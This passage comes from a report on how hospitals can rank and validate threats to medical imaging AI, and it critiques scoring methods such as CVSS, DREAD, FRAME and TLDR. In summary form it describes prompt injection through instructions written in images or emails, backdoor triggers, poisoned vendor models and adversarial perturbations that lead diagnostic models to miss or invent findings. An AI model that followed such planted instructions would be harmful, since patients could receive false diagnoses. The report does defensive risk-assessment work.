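By that test, written instructions are a strong candidate. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Akinci D'Antonoli, who spoke at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, said that such an attack once took advanced programming skills but now takes only curiosity and an internet connection. An outside clinic can already send an image containing the instructions, so the main remaining condition is that a hospital lets a vision-language model read it unsupervised. Faked tumours could also rise quickly in the ranking, because commercial image generators have replaced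 the networks that Mirsky and colleagues had to train, and AI agents may help with the break-in.

MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, according to Cunningham and Dotter. Most hospitals couldn't redo a whole ranking that often, but they could check whether any attack on their list has reached a new level.

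## How are the scores combined into a ranking?

Analysts need a rule for combining scores into a ranking, and the most common one is

risk = likelihood × severity

Multiplying likelihood by impact makes sense when both are real quantities. Suppose one attack has a 2% chance each year of making a model miss 150 cases of pneumonia, and another has a 1% chance of making it miss 500. The first causes an average of three missed cases a year and the second causes five, so the second should rank higher even though it is less likely.

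Hospitals rarely know such probabilities, so analysts usually rate both factors on a scale and multiply the ratings. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, do this for generative AI with scales from 1 to 5. A product of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium and 5 or less low. They tested the method on a chatbot that obeyed instructions hidden in customers' emails, and scored the attack 4 × 5 = 20. Their defences then cut the attacks' success rate from 80% to 15%, less than a fifth of what it had been, but they lowered the likelihood rating only from 4 to 2, which halved the score to 10.

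Such mismatches arise because the ratings are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. A likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2, but not necessarily twice as high. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that adding or multiplying such ratings has no defined meaning, although risk assessors routinely do it.

One of Krisper's examples, from earlier work by Cox, compares two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would probably count as "frequent". The small spill is "negligible" and gets a medium risk, while the large one is at least "marginal" and gets a high risk. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one. Krisper calls this error, in which the lesser risk is ranked higher, risk inversion.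 It could easily happen with an attack that harms a few patients a day for months.

### What CVSS and DREAD measure

The software industry rates flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). For the base score, an analyst records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complex the attack is, what privileges or help from a user it needs, and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Further ratings can adjust the score for the passage of time and for a particular organisation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a study of industry practice, cites a score of 7.5 for an Internet Explorer flaw that let attackers run their own code, but says it was unclear how to score flaws in machine-learning models.

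Elnawawy and colleagues note that CVSS omits how many users an attack affects, how easy the flaw is to detect, and how easy the damage is to repair. They also object that CVSS rates a loss of availability the same in a medical device as in a web application, even though in the device it could kill a patient. A hospital can partly correct for this by adjusting the score for its own environment.

CVSS rates one flaw at a time, which is a more serious problem for imaging. In Elnawawy and colleagues' example, a diabetic patient has a glucose meter whose readings an attacker can change and a phone whose data an attacker can only read. The phone's data help the attacker choose false readings that the model will accept, so the phone's flaw matters more than it appears to on its own. A flaw that exposes an imaging model's outputs could be just as useful to someone preparing a perturbation. CVSS also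 doesn't rate whether an attack transfers between models or whether a radiologist will look at the scan afterwards.

Microsoft's DREAD system has five ratings: damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. It considers the number of patients affected, which makes it better suited to ranking by scalability. According to Elnawawy and colleagues, it omits the ease of mitigation and doesn't show how a flaw in one component endangers the whole system. It also can't properly distinguish an attacker who reads data from one who changes them, though for a diagnostic model the first is a privacy breach and the second can lead to a missed tumour. The discoverability rating is also ambiguous, because a flaw that is easy to find helps both the attacker and the people trying to fix it.

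Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS, DREAD and two other scoring systems to 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. The scores barely varied between attacks, which makes them little help in ranking, so the researchers concluded that these systems are poorly suited to such attacks.

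But the scoring method may have caused some of the uniformity. Three AI models produced the ratings, and the researchers checked the models' reasoning, averaged the ratings and rounded the results. Averaging tends to pull scores towards the middle. To test the models, the researchers had them rate nine known software flaws. Their CVSS ratings exactly matched the official ones for seven, but the official ratings were already public, so the models may have seen them in training.

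Engineers use a similar method for accidents, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which multiplies severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, each rated from 1 to 10. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* rates inaccurate image processing at about 10, 5 and 8, for a product of 400, and corrupted images at about 8, 7 and 5, for a product of 280. Krisper objects that better detection lowers the product without reducing the hazard itself. The objection is fair for a single injury, but less so for a continuing attack, which reaches fewer patients if the hospital discovers it early.

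### FRAME

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, designed a method specifically for attacks on machine learning. It has three dimensions: the system's deployment environment, the characteristics of each attack, and the success rates in published research. The calculation works as follows:

1. The system's owner chooses a type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire. The answers about what this attacker can do, and how much each kind of failure would matter, become numbers from 0 to 1.
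2. For each attack, a program multiplies the numbers for all the conditions it requires. If an attack requires changing the model's input (0.5) and seeing its confidence (0.2), its feasibility is 0.1.
3. The program takes the logarithm of each feasibility and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.
4. It multiplies this figure by the attack's success rate in published experiments on similar systems. The result is the likelihood.
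5. It multiplies the likelihood by the impact, and then by 10 to give a score out of 10.

An attacker may be able to carry out the same attack digitally, by altering a file, or physically, as with a pattern on a camera lens. The program then combines the two likelihoods as 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical). With likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 0.44. Impact rises with the number of harms and their severity. (The printed formula for impact would make it fall, apparently because a "1 −" is missing.)

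FRAME's main advance over CVSS and DREAD is that it uses published success rates. FRAME also sets an attack's score to zero if the system makes the attack impossible. For example, an attack that needs to see the model's confidence gets zero if the attacker can see only the final answer.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working non-medical systems, including an email malware filter, a model that ranks image quality and one that scores product reviews. For the review model, with an attacker posing as a buyer, the top threat, with a score of 5.984, was submitting many versions of a review to find one that the model ranked highly.

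People who worked on each system saw its five highest-ranked attacks and said whether they agreed. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning then discussed the rankings together and rated their accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Agreeing with a plausible ranking is easier than producing the same one independently, and because the specialists rated the rankings together, we can't tell how much their separate ratings would have differed.

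FRAME would have other weaknesses if applied to a chest X-ray model. If the database had no close match, the program would use success rates from less similar systems, perhaps ones that classify everyday photographs. A language model extracted the database's records from research papers, and the 50 records that the researchers checked scored 0.8 out of 1 for accuracy. FRAME also has no separate dimension for the number of patients an attack could reach or the chance that a radiologist might catch the error. The specialists who reviewed it suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since a hospital could notice one that needs thousands.

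The rescaling in step 3 makes each attack's score depend on which other attacks are on the list, so adding an attack can reorder the others. Suppose attack A has a feasibility of 0.1 and succeeds 80% of the time, while attack B has a feasibility of 1 and succeeds 50% of the time. Both have an impact of 1. If the least feasible attack on the list has a feasibility of 0.01, A's rescaled feasibility is 0.5 and B's is 1, so A scores 4 and B scores 5. Adding a nearly impossible attack with a feasibility of 0.0001 raises A's rescaled feasibility to 0.75 and its score to 6. A then ranks above B, which still scores 5, although neither attack has changed.

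### TLDR: 23 attacks on imaging devices

*A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices* (Mahler, Elovici and Shahar, 2020) presents a ranking specifically for medical imaging. Its method is called TLDR, which stands for threat identification, likelihood, severity decomposition and risk integration.

They drew diagrams of a generic imaging device, a CT scanner, an MRI scanner and an ultrasound machine, and used them to list 23 possible attacks. Fifteen were already known and eight were new. Eleven could affect almost any imaging device, seven were specific to CT, four to MRI and one to ultrasound.

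Rating the likelihood of 23 unfamiliar attacks is hard, so the researchers broke each attack down into general patterns. They took eight patterns from CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, and added one of their own, interference with a device's surrounding hardware or sensors. Four security experts, all heads of information security at large health organisations, rated each pattern. The averages, out of 5, were:

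| Attack pattern | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Targeted malware | 4.5 |
| Collecting data from common storage locations | 3.75 |
| Disabling a network route | 3.5 |
| Manipulating files | 3 |
| Blocking access to a resource | 3 |
| Changing configuration files | 2.75 |
| Forcing a system to reset | 2.75 |
| Interfering with surrounding hardware or sensors | 2.25 |
| Jamming | 1.75 |

Four heads of radiology at large hospitals rated the severity of each attack from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged the likelihoods of the patterns in each attack, converted the average to a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplied it by the severity.

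The attack in second place disrupts the link between patients and their images, so that a scan ends up in the wrong person's record. It combines targeted malware (4.5), file manipulation (3) and data collection (3.75):

(4.5 + 3 + 3.75)/3 = 3.75, and 3.75/5 = 0.75

The experts had also rated the likelihood of all 23 attacks directly, and the calculated likelihoods were 0.13 higher on average. Mahler and colleagues therefore subtracted 0.13 from every one. With a severity of 4.75, the risk is

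(0.75 − 0.13) × 4.75 = 2.945

These are the top four attacks, with three lower ones for comparison:

| Place | Attack | Severity | Likelihood after the shift | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ransomware | 4.75 | 0.77 | 3.658 |
| 2 | Disrupted patient-to-image link | 4.75 | 0.62 | 2.945 |
| 3 | Altered exam results | 4.5 | 0.62 | 2.79 |
| 4 | Wrong dose of contrast material | 4.5 | 0.595 | 2.678 |
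| 5= | Radiation overdose from a CT scanner | 4.5 | 0.553 | 2.489 |
| 11 | Leaked patient information | 3.25 | 0.62 | 2.015 |
| 12 | False data on the technologist's monitor | 4.25 | 0.47 | 1.998 |

Subtracting the same amount from every likelihood can change the ranking, because the method then multiplies the likelihoods by different severities. The leak ranks above the false monitor data only because of this subtraction. Without it, the leak would score 0.75 × 3.25 = 2.44 and the false monitor data 0.6 × 4.25 = 2.55.

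**TLDR ranks 23 attacks on imaging devices, none of which is aimed at a diagnostic model.** The closest is altering the exam results, which includes adding or removing tumours, as CT-GAN does. But a perturbation calculated from a model's parameters and a universal pattern that needs no new calculation would both count as file manipulation and get the same likelihood. A hospital could therefore use TLDR to compare ransomware with forged scans, but not to compare different ways of fooling its model.

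In a follow-up with the same 23 attacks, Mahler, Shalom and colleagues (2022), in *A Cyber-Security Risk Assessment Methodology for Medical Imaging Devices*, divided severity into six aspects. Four radiologists rated each aspect of each attack, and the overall severity is a weighted sum:

severity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆s₆

Each s is the rating for one aspect, and each w is the weight the hospital gives that aspect. The researchers also tested how consistent the ratings were.

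The weights can change the ranking. In an invented example with two aspects, ransomware rates 3 for direct harm to patients and 5 for lost service, while altered scans rate 5 and 1. With equal weights, ransomware is more severe, at 4 against 3. If the hospital gives patient harm a weight of 0.8 and lost service 0.2, altered scans are more severe, at 4.2 against 3.4. Publishing the weights at least lets others see and dispute them.

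### Steps and alternatives

Mahler and colleagues averaged the patterns because they treated them as equally likely options from which an attacker might choose. That doesn't fit the disrupted patient link very well. By their own description, malware on the scanner's control computer disrupts the link by manipulating files, and the attacker also needs inside knowledge. If all three steps must succeed, their likelihoods should be multiplied:

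0.9 × 0.6 × 0.75 ≈ 0.41

This assumes that the ratings are probabilities and that the steps are independent. The steps probably aren't independent, because malware already on the computer makes it easier to manipulate files. But an attack that needs every step can't be more likely than its least likely step, rated 0.6 here, so the average of 0.75 is too high however the steps are related.

Averaging can also make an attack look easier when it needs an extra step. File manipulation alone has a likelihood of 0.6. If it also requires malware, which has a likelihood of 0.9, the average rises to 0.75, whereas multiplying the two gives 0.54. Before the shift, ransomware scores 1.2 times as high as the disrupted link with averaging and 2.2 times as high with multiplication. Ransomware ranks first with either method, but multiplication would raise the scores of attacks with few steps relative to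 those with many.

When an attacker has several alternative routes, averaging their ratings understates the risk. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) assessed a healthcare system built around a language model and described five routes to a false diagnosis. They rated prompt injection 4 out of 5 because it requires only ordinary user access and no medical knowledge. Intercepting a web session got 3, and tampering with the model got 2 to 3 because it requires access to the parameters or the training process. They multiplied the easiest route's rating of 4 by an impact of 5 to get 20. Averaging all five routes would have given about 15.5, and each harder route an analyst added would have lowered the score further, even though another way to attack a system doesn't make it safer.

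Attack trees are diagrams that show which steps an attacker needs together and which are alternatives. Poisoning the model, for example, requires access to the training data, a model that is still being retrained, and weak data filtering. An analyst can multiply the probabilities of the steps along each route, then take the most likely route.

### A ranking for one hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a pneumonia model from a vendor with 100 customers. The hospital also uses a vision-language model to draft reports, including for scans from outside clinics. Its analyst scores seven attacks, plus ransomware for comparison, from 1 to 4 on three criteria. On each criterion, a higher score means a more pressing threat.

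- *Ease of access* is 4 minus the attack's overall grade on the access scale, so an attack open to any stranger gets 4 and one that needs a model's parameters gets 1.
- *Scalability* is 1 if each image needs new work, and 2 if one preparation works on many images but someone must insert it into each. It is 3 if the attack runs automatically on a whole hospital's scans, and 4 if it can reach many hospitals at once.
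- *Demonstration* is 1 for an argument, 2 for a test on an open model, 3 for a closed model or a diagnostic product, and 4 for a working hospital or a real incident.

| Attack | Ease of access | Scalability | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware (comparison) | 2: needs a way into the network | 4: one attack hit 54 Irish hospitals | 4: happens regularly |
| Instruction written in an image | 3: an outside clinic can send it | 2: reusable text, but someone must send each image | 3: worked on GPT-4o and others |
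| Universal perturbation at the gateway | 2: needs an intruder or insider | 3: a program alters every scan | 2: worked on open pathology models |
| Faked or erased tumour | 2: needs access to other people's scans | 3: malware can do it unaided | 2: fooled radiologists, but only on public scans |
| Corrupted vendor model | 1: needs control of the model | 4: reaches all 100 customers | 2: worked on models that researchers trained |
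| Backdoor with a visible trigger | 2: needs some of the training data | 2: each image needs the mark | 2: worked on small X-rays |
| Perturbation of one's own image | 2: needs a good surrogate | 1: each image needs its own perturbation | 3: worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| PGD on another patient's image | 1: needs the model's parameters | 1: each image needs its own perturbation | 2: worked on models that researchers trained |

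The analyst could add the three scores or multiply them. A third option is strict priority, which means ranking the attacks by ease of access, breaking ties by scalability, and breaking any remaining ties by demonstration.

| Attack | Scores | Sum (place) | Product (place) | Place with access first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 2, 4, 4 | 10 (1) | 32 (1) | 2 |
| Instruction in an image | 3, 2, 3 | 8 (2) | 18 (2) | 1 |
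| Universal perturbation | 2, 3, 2 | 7 (3=) | 12 (3=) | 3= |
| Faked or erased tumour | 2, 3, 2 | 7 (3=) | 12 (3=) | 3= |
| Corrupted vendor model | 1, 4, 2 | 7 (3=) | 8 (5=) | 7 |
| Backdoor with a trigger | 2, 2, 2 | 6 (6=) | 8 (5=) | 5 |
| Perturbation of one's own image | 2, 1, 3 | 6 (6=) | 6 (7) | 6 |
| PGD on another patient's image | 1, 1, 2 | 4 (8) | 2 (8) | 8 |

All three methods rank the written instruction highest among attacks on a model. The corrupted vendor model ties for third by sum but is second from last by strict priority.

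Severity isn't in the table, but the hospital can use it to break ties. For example, the universal perturbation and the faked or erased tumour have identical scores. The faked or erased tumour should rank higher at a hospital where radiologists read every scan, because it deceives the radiologist as well as the AI.

### Why the methods disagree

Three hypothetical attacks with scores of (4, 1, 4), (3, 3, 3) and (2, 4, 3) each have a sum of 9, but their products are 16, 27 and 24. Multiplication favours scores that are close together, because a single 1 keeps the product low. Ranking strictly by access first puts (4, 1, 4) at the top, although it has the lowest product.

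Each rule relies on an assumption about how the criteria trade off. In a sum, an extra point counts the same at any score, whereas in a product, going from 1 to 2 doubles the result and going from 3 to 4 adds only a third. Strict priority is the only one of the three rules that suits ordinal scores, because it uses their order and not the distances between them. Its drawback is that one point of access outweighs any difference in scalability, even the difference between one patient and thousands.

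The numbers are also arbitrary. The analyst could replace 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 1, 2, 4 and 8 without changing the order of the scores. The corrupted vendor model would then have a sum of 1 + 8 + 2 = 11 and the written instruction 4 + 2 + 4 = 10, so the vendor attack would move up to second place. Multiplying the new numbers gives the same ranking as adding the old ones. Choosing between a sum and a product is therefore partly a choice of numbers, and an analyst who chooses without a reason is letting arbitrary numbers determine the ranking.

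Krisper also warns about correlated criteria. Researchers tend to demonstrate easy attacks sooner, so an attack's ease may be counted twice, under both access and demonstration. Attacks that score high on either access or scalability often score low on the other. Krisper cites Cox's finding that when one factor rises as another falls, a risk matrix can do worse than a random ranking.

### Which places survive a one-point change?

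Another analyst could easily score an attack one point higher or lower. To see how much that would affect the ranking, the hospital can change each score by one point in turn, keeping the others fixed, and recalculate the ranking each time.

- With the sum, ransomware always stays first and PGD on another patient's image always stays last. All the other places can change.
- With the product, only last place is safe. If the analyst lowers ransomware's ease of access from 2 to 1, its product falls from 32 to 16 and the written instruction, at 18, takes first place.
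- With strict priority, no place is safe. If the analyst raises the vendor attack's ease of access from 1 to 2, it jumps from seventh to third.

PGD on another patient's image stays in the bottom two no matter how the scores are combined or which score is changed. This is the most stable result in the ranking, and it concerns one of the attacks that researchers study most. The middle ranks are too unstable to justify funding one defence over another.

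### Using quantities instead

Krisper would replace such scores with estimates of real quantities, each with a range to show the uncertainty. The invented figures from the earlier example allow this for two of the hospital's attacks. The universal perturbation at a gateway made the model miss 150 cases of pneumonia, and the corrupted vendor model missed 9,000. The vendor attack reaches 60 times as many patients, though its scalability score is only one point higher, at 4 rather than 3. It therefore causes more expected harm if it is more than a sixtieth as likely as the gateway attack.

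Suppose the analyst thinks the gateway attack has a 0.5% to 5% chance of happening in a year and the vendor attack a 0.01% to 0.5% chance. The expected number of missed cases is then 0.75 to 7.5 a year for the gateway attack and 0.9 to 45 for the vendor attack. These ranges overlap, so either attack could rank higher. A computer can draw a random value from each range thousands of times and count how often each attack has the higher one. If every doubling within a range is equally likely, so that a value is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, the vendor attack has the higher value in about three-quarters of the draws.

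Adding the scores gives a tie between the gateway attack and the vendor attack, while multiplying them or applying strict priority ranks the gateway attack higher. The simulation ranks the vendor attack higher, but it depends on probabilities that the analyst guessed and that no hospital has yet been able to measure.

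## How can a ranking be validated?

The hospital's ranking changed with the rule for combining its scores, so careful arithmetic does not prove that an order is right. "Validated" can refer to any of five tests, and a ranking can pass one while failing the others:

| Question | How to find out | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do raters agree? | Several people score the same attacks separately | They may all make the same mistake |
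| Do different methods give the same order? | Rank the same attacks by two methods | Both may rely on the same bad scores |
| Do practitioners find the scenarios realistic? | Ask people who run such systems | A plausible attack may not work |
| Do the attacks succeed in the real setting? | Try them on the hospital's system or a copy | Perhaps no one wants to carry them out |
| Does the ranking predict incidents? | Record it, wait, and compare it with events | Attackers may change their habits |

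Only prediction directly checks whether the most pressing threats are at the top. It is also the test that needs the most data.

### Comparing two orders

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

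Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's places in the two lists. Suppose one analyst ranks five attacks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same attacks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four attacks differ by one place and one doesn't move, so the squared differences add up to 4:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8

Two rankings can be highly correlated and still disagree about which threats a hospital should address. For the eight threats in the hospital's example, ranking by sum and ranking by access first give a correlation of 0.83, allowing for ties. Yet the corrupted vendor model falls from joint third to seventh, so a hospital that could afford to address five threats would include it only when ranking by sum.

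### TLDR and its own experts

Mahler and colleagues tried to validate TLDR's likelihoods statistically. Their four security experts made direct estimates for the 23 attacks before rating the general attack patterns, so that the pattern ratings could not influence those estimates. The researchers then correlated TLDR's likelihoods with each expert's direct estimates. For comparison, they did the same with the average of the four experts' direct estimates.

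| Correlation with the direct estimates of | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR's calculated likelihoods | 0.414 | 0.365 | 0.368 | −0.371 |
| The average direct estimate | 0.271 | 0.837 | 0.141 | 0.445 |

Three of the four correlations in the table show weak agreement between the experts and TLDR's figures, and the fourth shows disagreement, although Mahler and colleagues write that the experts "strongly agree" with the figures. The highest correlation, 0.414, is on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.050).

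Mahler and colleagues also argue that TLDR makes it easier to reach a consensus, because two of the four experts did not agree significantly with the average direct estimate. By the same standard, at most one agreed with TLDR. The experts' ratings had an average correlation of 0.19 with TLDR and 0.42 with the average direct estimate, although the second figure is inflated because each expert's own ratings are part of that average. Four people who rated the attacks at random, using the scale equally widely, would each have a correlation of about 0.5 with their joint average. Mahler and colleagues are therefore probably right that the experts didn't agree with one another, but they don't show that TLDR solved this problem.

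Their other check was a paired t-test, which asks whether the average difference between two sets of figures is larger than chance would explain:

t = (average difference)/(s/√n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of attacks. At first t was 5.756, with a p-value below 0.00001, so TLDR's likelihoods were clearly higher than the experts'. The researchers then subtracted 0.13, the average difference, from every TLDR likelihood and ran the test again. This time t was 0.043 and p was 0.966, which they took as a sign that TLDR's estimates are as valid as direct ones. **But subtracting the average difference makes the top of the fraction almost zero whatever the data, so the test was all but certain to find no difference.**

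A t-test can't validate an order because it only compares averages. Likelihoods of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 have the same average as 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, but they rank three attacks in opposite orders. I calculated from the first t-value that the differences between TLDR's estimates and the experts' had a standard deviation of about 0.11. TLDR's likelihoods for the 23 attacks have a standard deviation of only about 0.09. So even after the shift, the two sets of estimates typically differed on an attack by roughly as much as TLDR's likelihoods differed between attacks.

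In the 2022 follow-up on severity, Mahler and colleagues took groups of two to four radiologists and correlated each group's severity ranking with the rankings of its own members. With TLDR's six aspects of severity, the correlations were significant for groups of every size. With existing methods, they were not significant for groups smaller than four. Membership inflates these correlations too, since two people rating at random would each have a correlation of about 0.7 with their joint average. But the same inflation applied to the existing methods, which did worse, so dividing severity into aspects may well make the ratings more consistent. Consistent ratings don't show that the attacks rated most severe would do the most harm.

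### Do people give the same score twice?

Four experts are too few to show how much scores depend on who assigns them. Better evidence exists for CVSS, the software industry's system for rating security flaws. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four flaws each.

The raters often disagreed about basic facts, including how an attacker reaches the flaw. This is close to what this report calls required access. One flaw let an attacker take over a computer through a malicious PDF. About 60% of raters called the attack local, because the flaw is in a program on the victim's machine, and 40% called it a network attack, because the file arrives by email. A forged scan from an outside clinic would raise the same question. For another flaw, 58% said the victim had to do something for the attack to work.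 The agreement coefficient for that question was 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random answers would give.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants again rated two of the flaws they had originally rated, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity category. In total, 51 of the 118 ratings (43%) changed. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but people who knew the CVSS instructions were more accurate. About 30% had never read them.

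These figures probably overstate the usual inconsistency, because Wunder and colleagues chose flaws and questions that experts had found troublesome. Still, the flaws were common types, and CVSS has official definitions and worked examples. A hospital that invents its own scale from 1 to 4 is unlikely to get more consistent ratings unless it defines each number in writing and checks that its staff apply the scale consistently.

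### When methods disagree, and when the method is wrong

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied four scoring systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months. The systems agreed very little. Only five flaws ranked in the top 100 under all four systems, according to *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026).

Scoring systems can disagree because they measure different things, so low agreement doesn't prove that any of them is bad. For example, CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit it within 30 days. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) makes this point about a similar comparison. But it also found that two successive versions of CVSS often gave the same flaw different severities, which is harder to explain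 by a difference in purpose.

Some methods give the wrong order even when everyone agrees on the scores. A risk matrix, for example, is a grid that assigns a risk level to each combination of likelihood and severity categories. In a 2008 critique, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

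Wide categories hide large differences. *A Risk Assessment Framework Proposal Based on Bow-Tie Analysis* uses a matrix for the sharing of medical images in which a risk counts as low if its probability and severity are each low or medium. If "medium" extended up to a 50% chance per year and up to 100 patients harmed, an attack with a 1% chance of harming one patient would get the same label as an attack with a 50% chance of harming 100, although the second does 5,000 times as much expected harm.

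Cox also showed that a matrix can reverse the true order. Take a grid with two levels of likelihood and two of severity, both running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5:

| | Likelihood | Severity | Matrix label | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.4 (low) | 0.4 (low) | Low | 0.16 |
| Attack B | 0.1 (low) | 0.7 (high) | Medium | 0.07 |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A carries more than twice the risk. Such reversals are most common when one factor tends to fall as the other rises, as often happens with ease of access and scalability. Agreement between raters would not reveal the error, because each attack is in its correct cell.

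### Asking the people who run the systems

To validate FRAME's rankings, Shapira and colleagues relied on the opinions of system owners and outside specialists. The specialists rated the rankings as a whole and also the scores of individual attacks, giving those scores an average of 9.2 out of 10 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance.

The owners and specialists all judged a finished ranking. In a stricter test, the owners would rank the attacks before seeing the result. The researchers could also show some owners a shuffled list. If those owners approved of it almost as readily, approval of the real ranking would be little evidence that it is right.

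Practitioners can still catch mistakes that a formula misses, such as including an attack that needs a connection the hospital doesn't have. They are less able to judge how often criminals will attempt an attack. The survey of healthcare workers showed this limit, because its questions about access to model parameters went mostly to nurses, pharmacists and managers.

### Testing predictions against real attacks

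Researchers can check a ranking of ordinary software flaws against which ones attackers later exploited. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, did this to compare the scoring systems CVSS and EPSS. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, so that later news couldn't influence the ranking. They then took the top 5% of flaws under each system and counted how many the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws over the next 180 days.

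| | Flaws published March–December 2025 | Flaws published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws each system selected | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that CISA later listed | 40 | 11 |
| Listed flaws that EPSS caught | 16 | 3 |
| Listed flaws that CVSS caught | 5 | 4 |
| Expected from a random selection | 2 | 0.6 |

EPSS did much better than CVSS in 2025, but the result for early 2026 depends on how Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties between CVSS scores. In that period, 169 flaws scored above 9.8 on CVSS, and one of them was later exploited. The 589 remaining places went to flaws that scored exactly 9.8, but 1,434 flaws had that score, including four that were later exploited. CVSS could therefore have caught from one to five exploited flaws, depending on which of the tied flaws were included. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave priority to the flaws published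 earliest, and CVSS caught four. Choosing at random among the tied flaws would have caught 2.6 on average, slightly fewer than EPSS.

In 2025, CVSS could have caught at most nine of the 40 flaws that attackers went on to exploit, however its ties were broken, so the lead of EPSS did not depend on the tie-breaking. But even with daily data on tens of thousands of flaws, the two systems together missed 21 of the 40.

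Other tests of EPSS have had mixed results. In an analysis of flaws in CISA's catalogue, Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% had ever reached an EPSS probability of 50% before CISA listed them. They conclude that EPSS rarely predicts exploitation. That conclusion seems too harsh, because only about one flaw in a thousand in Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 data was later listed. When listing is this rare, a probability of 5% is already a strong warning, and a system can rank flaws usefully without ever going above 50%. *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports much higher EPSS scores for exploited flaws than for others, but leaves open whether the scores can predict exploitation, which they cannot do if they rise only after attacks begin.

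### Why prediction is harder for imaging AI

Nobody can check a ranking of attacks on diagnostic models against confirmed incidents, because there are none. Van Devender and McDonald's *A Quantitative Risk Assessment Framework for the Cybersecurity of Networked Medical Devices* describes the same difficulty for medical devices in general, where there is little historical data and nobody has validated the forecasts.

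A few real attacks would help validate a ranking, but not much. If a hospital ranks eight threats, the next attack has a one in four chance of being in the top two by luck alone. The chance is one in 16 for two attacks in a row and one in 64 for three. Three successes would therefore be fairly good evidence for the ranking, provided that the attacks were independent. If the same gang used the same method at three hospitals, those attacks would count as little more than one.

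Public incidents are also a biased sample, because ransomware is easier to notice than an attack on a model. A ranking that put the most noticeable attacks first would therefore seem to predict well even if less noticeable attacks were more common. The decoy servers described earlier received no altered scans, so they provide no cases either.

A good ranking can also look wrong because a hospital acted on it. If the hospital blocks the top threat, that attack won't succeed there. An analyst can allow for this by predicting attempted attacks as well as successful ones, or by comparing hospitals that acted on the ranking with hospitals that didn't.

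In the meantime, hospitals can test their forecasters. Van Devender and McDonald cite research in which people became better at estimating probabilities after practising on questions and getting immediate feedback. They also cite a study in which researchers gave more weight to experts who had done well on such questions. A hospital could ask its experts how likely it is that a hospital in their region will lose its PACS to ransomware within three months, then compare their estimates with what happens. Someone who is good at predicting ransomware may not be good at predicting attacks on models, but the exercise would at least expose experts who are always too confident.

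### Checks that are possible now

The hospital in the earlier example did a sensitivity analysis by changing one score at a time by one point. It could also leave out each rater in turn, try other weights and break ties in every possible way. It should then publish a range for each attack, such as "third to seventh" for the corrupted vendor model. Results can also depend on where the scores come from. Most of the CVSS scores that Martinuz and Ceravolo used came from outside organisations rather than the US national vulnerability database. Without those scores, CVSS would have caught one exploited flaw in 2025 instead of five.

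A security team can test the ranking on a copy of the hospital's system by installing the same versions of the gateway, the PACS and the model on an isolated network and filling the archive with anonymized scans. For each attack, the team should start with only the access listed as necessary in the ranking. If an attack graded as easy needs an administrator's password, its grade is wrong. The team should record how often the attack succeeds, how long it takes, and whether the hospital's monitoring detects it. *FORGE* (2026) criticizes EPSS for lacking this kind of check, since EPSS considers whether exploit code exists but not whether it works.

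The number of attempts matters, especially when an attack fails. If none of 30 altered scans misleads the model, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Testing on a copy of the system can show whether an attack is feasible, but not how likely it is, because the test can't show whether anyone would want to carry it out.

*Automated audits.* Many hospitals have no one who can run such attacks, and AI agents may be able to do part of the work. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, a study from July 2026, gave agents a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions. Each agent had to write its own code for four tests and combine the results into a score out of 100:

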